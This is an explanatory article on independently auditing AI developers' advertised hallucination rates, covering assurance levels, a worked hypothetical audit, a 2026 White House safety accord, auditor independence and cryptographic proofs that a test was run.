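AAL-4, very high assurance, is designed to work even if the company is trying to cheat. It involves several independent teams, unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and hardware that keeps tamper-evident records. Few people would need that much certainty about a hallucination rate, but it could be useful for verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China.

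Brundage and colleagues estimate that AAL-1 costs $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 costs $1 million or more, and the top two levels cost several million dollars a year, but they stress that these figures are very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI because auditors can already do it, and even a limited outside check is better evidence than a company's assessment of itself. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, whose risks justify the extra expense. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of that year. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible at the time.

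For hallucination rates, the important step is from AAL-1 to AAL-2, because an AAL-2 auditor can look at the developer's other results. An AAL-1 audit adds fairly little to what Artificial Analysis can learn by buying access.

### Following one figure through an audit

Suppose a developer advertises that 2.2% of its model's responses contain a major factual error. An AI grader found 44 such responses in a sample of 2,000. The table shows a hypothetical audit of this figure.

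| Step | What the auditor finds | Error rate | What the step can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the list of all runs | Four runs of 2,000 responses, with 44, 56, 58 and 62 errors | 2.8% | Selective reporting |
| Confirm the model version | The tested model matches the one on sale | no change | A special version or setting used for the test |
| Rerun a sample | The grader flags 14 of 500 new responses | no change | Invented or altered results |
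| Have people regrade a sample | The grader raised some false alarms and missed more errors | 3.2% | Grader error |
| Sample production traffic | 106 errors in 2,000 real responses | 5.3% | An unrepresentative test |

The developer reported its grader's count correctly, yet the rate in ordinary use is more than twice the advertised one.

The developer's list of runs shows four runs with a total of 220 errors in 8,000 responses, or about 2.8%. The developer published the lowest error rate of the four. Without the list, the auditor would need about 6,000 new prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting that the error rate measured by the grader was 2.8%, not the published figure.

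It is hard for an auditor to know that the list of tests is complete. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing a company's activities with its use of computing power, but this works best for large training runs. A hidden test of 2,000 responses would barely show in those records, because a popular chatbot produces far more than that in a minute. The auditor would do better to question the staff who ran the tests and to compare the list with the grader's logs, since every test response has to pass through the grader. A developer that deleted both sets of logs could probably defeat an AAL-2 audit. Only AAL-4 is meant to catch such relatively small hidden jobs.

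An auditor can test whether two copies of a model are the same version by sending both the same prompts many times and comparing how often each answer appears. The repetition is necessary because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. This test would have exposed the difference between the Llama 4 version that Meta entered on Chatbot Arena and the one it released.

The auditor must also compare the settings, because a company can change a model's behaviour without changing the model. It might give the model a new search tool, loosen a filter, or send some users' questions to a different model at busy times. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift.

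If the logged results are real, the grader should flag about 14 of the 500 new responses in the rerun, though any count from 7 to 21 would be consistent with the logs. A rerun of this size would therefore reliably expose invented results only if the grader's true flag rate were about 5% or higher. It also can't show whether the grader is accurate, because the auditor uses the same grader.

In the regrading, two people check responses from the four runs without seeing the grader's verdicts. They find major errors in 80 of a sample of 100 responses the grader flagged, and in 10 of a sample of 1,000 it passed. At those rates, about 176 of all 220 flagged responses and 78 of all 7,780 passed responses contain major errors. The total is about 254 of 8,000 responses, or 3.2%, with a 95% interval of very roughly 2.5% to 4%.

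If the two people had read only flagged responses, they would have lowered the estimate from 2.8% to 2.2% and confirmed the advertised figure by accident.

In this example, the model makes major errors in 2.5% of its answers to general questions and 9.5% of its answers about user-supplied documents. Only 10% of the test prompts involved documents, compared with 40% of requests in production. That difference alone raises the overall rate of major errors from 3.2% to 5.3%.

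The plan's list of typical AAL-2 access does not include users' conversations, although Brundage and colleagues want tests to reflect real use, so an auditor would have to ask for them specifically. To protect privacy, the auditor could work on the developer's premises, read conversations with identifying details removed, and take away only the counts. The auditor should choose the random sample and record how much traffic the privacy rules exclude. If they exclude 30% of traffic, and the error rate there is twice the 5.3% found in the rest, the overall rate is 6.9%.

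This work is affordable. The two people would each read 3,100 responses, including those from production traffic. At 15 minutes per response, they would together spend 1,550 hours, which would cost $155,000 at $100 an hour.

### What six developers have promised

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the two-page text. Each company should have:

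- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives the findings and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The list refers to SpaceX instead of xAI. The White House did not set a date for the auditors to finish their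 work.

The promises are voluntary. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no means of enforcing them. President Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI. He didn't mention the Federal Trade Commission, which has acted against companies for exaggerated accuracy claims.

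The accord also names no auditors, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticizes the accord for not defining who is qualified to audit, what counts as independent or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism is fair, because a company could hire the firm that designed its controls, agree on a narrow scope and still meet the December deadline.

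The accord, as Mascellino describes it, does not require auditors to look at hallucination rates. The risks it lists are cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems. An auditor could interpret the clause on whether models behave as intended broadly enough to include hallucination, since OpenAI listed GPT-6 Astra's hallucination benchmark among its alignment results. But an auditor could also approve all of a company's controls without examining any records of factual errors. A buyer who sees "independently audited" beside a 2% hallucination rate should ask whether the audit checked that rate.

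A June 2026 executive order has a similar focus. It lets US security agencies see the models most capable of cyberattacks before release if the developer agrees, but does not let the government block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closer to requiring outside tests. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to have independent evaluators examine their most advanced models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. The code focuses on large-scale dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control over AI.

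California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but they don't have to hire any. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act also targets disasters. These provisions wouldn't cover a chatbot that gives many people slightly wrong tax advice. The EU's separate duty to declare accuracy, which has been postponed, doesn't cover general chatbots either.

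### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a developer for income has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want a rule that payment can't depend on the result, but they concede that this isn't enough, because an auditor may still expect to lose the next contract after a harsh report. Letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused trouble in other industries. The dispute over OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath shows that AI testing already has the same problem.

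Brundage and colleagues borrow several safeguards from financial auditing. Lead auditors should own no shares in the developer they audit, and their firms shouldn't sell it consulting services. People who move between an auditor and a developer should first wait a set period. Standard contracts would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient auditor. An oversight body could inspect the audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation, as a US board has done for the auditors of public companies since the accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere.

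Another common safeguard limits how much of a firm's income may come from one client, usually to 10% or 15%. If an audit firm worked only for the accord's six signatories and earned the same from each, each would provide about 17% of its income. The limit would have to be higher, or the firm would need other clients.

It would be better if developers had no say in who audits them. An oversight body could collect a fee from every developer, keep a list of qualified auditors and assign them by lot. Auditors would then have no contract with the developer to lose. Brundage and colleagues want auditors' pay to come from a source other than the developer at AAL-3 and above, and call for progress on alternatives for the whole field by the end of 2026. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor.

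A large customer could also arrange this. If a group of hospitals commissioned one audit of a note-writing tool and made the vendor's cooperation a condition of purchase, the auditor would work for the people who rely on the figure. The hospitals would have to pay, but they could share the cost.

### Secrets, scarce experts and frequent updates

Developers worry that auditors will leak trade secrets, and users may not want strangers to read their conversations. Companies negotiating mergers handle similar worries by letting a small team read sensitive files in a controlled room. Brundage and colleagues recommend the same for AI audits, along with monitored computers and penalties for leaks.

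Some proposals would let a company publish a shortened report while its board, and sometimes a regulator, gets the full one. Withholding details seems reasonable for security flaws. A company has much less reason to withhold the details behind a hallucination rate, because the number of runs, the errors in each, the regrading results and the model version don't show how it built the model. The US drug regulator sees companies' full trial data, but doctors needed the regulator's published reviews to find out which antidepressant trials had failed.

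The published report should state what the auditors left out and why, including any access the company refused. If a company refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

Qualified people are scarce, and many of the best own shares in the companies they would examine. The plan would let former employees do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor with no such stake, and would combine specialist testers with accounting or security firms. Desai also argues that technical testers and traditional auditors have different skills and that neither can judge every part of an AI system. Hallucination audits should be among the easier ones to staff. An audit like the invented example needs statisticians, fact-checkers and, for medical or legal questions, doctors or lawyers. Only the check of the model version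 requires much knowledge of how models work.

Outdated audits are a harder problem. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra at the start of September. A three-month AAL-2 audit of GPT-5.6 would have ended after its successor was on sale. Brundage and colleagues warn that some findings could become misleading within days or weeks, even without a new model.

They want each finding to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse when one of these changes significantly. Auditors would review things that change slowly, such as management, once or twice a year, new models when they come out, and everyday behaviour continuously and automatically. Desai describes an existing scheme that combines a standard security audit with tests that auditors run on AI agents every quarter.

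An auditor of hallucination rates could spend the first few months checking how the developer draws its prompts, how well the grader works and whether the log records every run. For each later release, the developer would rerun the approved test, and the auditor would check the new model's version and regrade a fresh sample of its responses. Regrading is necessary each time because a grader that works well on one model's answers may do badly on another's. Having two people read each of 1,100 responses takes 550 hours in total, which a team of eight could finish in about two weeks. The auditor couldn't sample production traffic until people had used the new model.

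### Proving that a test was run

Technology could replace some of the trust that an audit requires. One approach uses a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read or change while it is working. It could prove a test result in four steps:

1. The developer publishes a hash of the model and a hash of the test, the short strings that would reveal any later change to either file.
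2. The enclave loads both files and computes the hashes itself.
3. It runs the test and signs a record of the hashes and the result, using a secret key that the chip's manufacturer built in.
4. Anyone can check the signature and compare the hashes with those the developer published.

Outsiders would then know that this model produced this result on this test, without seeing the model or the questions. If the enclave also ran the grader, the record could cover the grading too. An outside tester could supply the questions without showing them to the developer. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software for tests that protect both sides in this way on Nvidia chips, but only with small systems that weren't in commercial use.

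Enclaves require trust in the chip's manufacturer and in everybody who handled the chip. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this by relying on mathematics instead. The developer computes a proof that a model with a certain hash gave a certain answer, and anyone can verify the proof without seeing the model. But computing the proof takes far more processing than generating the answer, which makes the method impractical for thousands of long responses from a leading model.

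Either method could confirm the model version and make a rerun unnecessary, as long as customers could also check that their own answers came from a model with the same hash. But a proof covers only the calculation that someone chose to run. The developer in the invented audit could give a valid proof that its model made 44 flagged errors in 2,000 responses without revealing the three worse runs, the errors the grader missed, or the shortage of questions about documents.

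A chip could count the tests it had run, which would help reveal hidden runs, but the developer could do the runs it wanted to hide on a different machine. No proof can detect the other two faults, because calculations on the test files can't show what users ask or whether a statement about the world is true. If proofs took over the technical checks, auditors could spend more time reading responses and comparing the test with real traffic.
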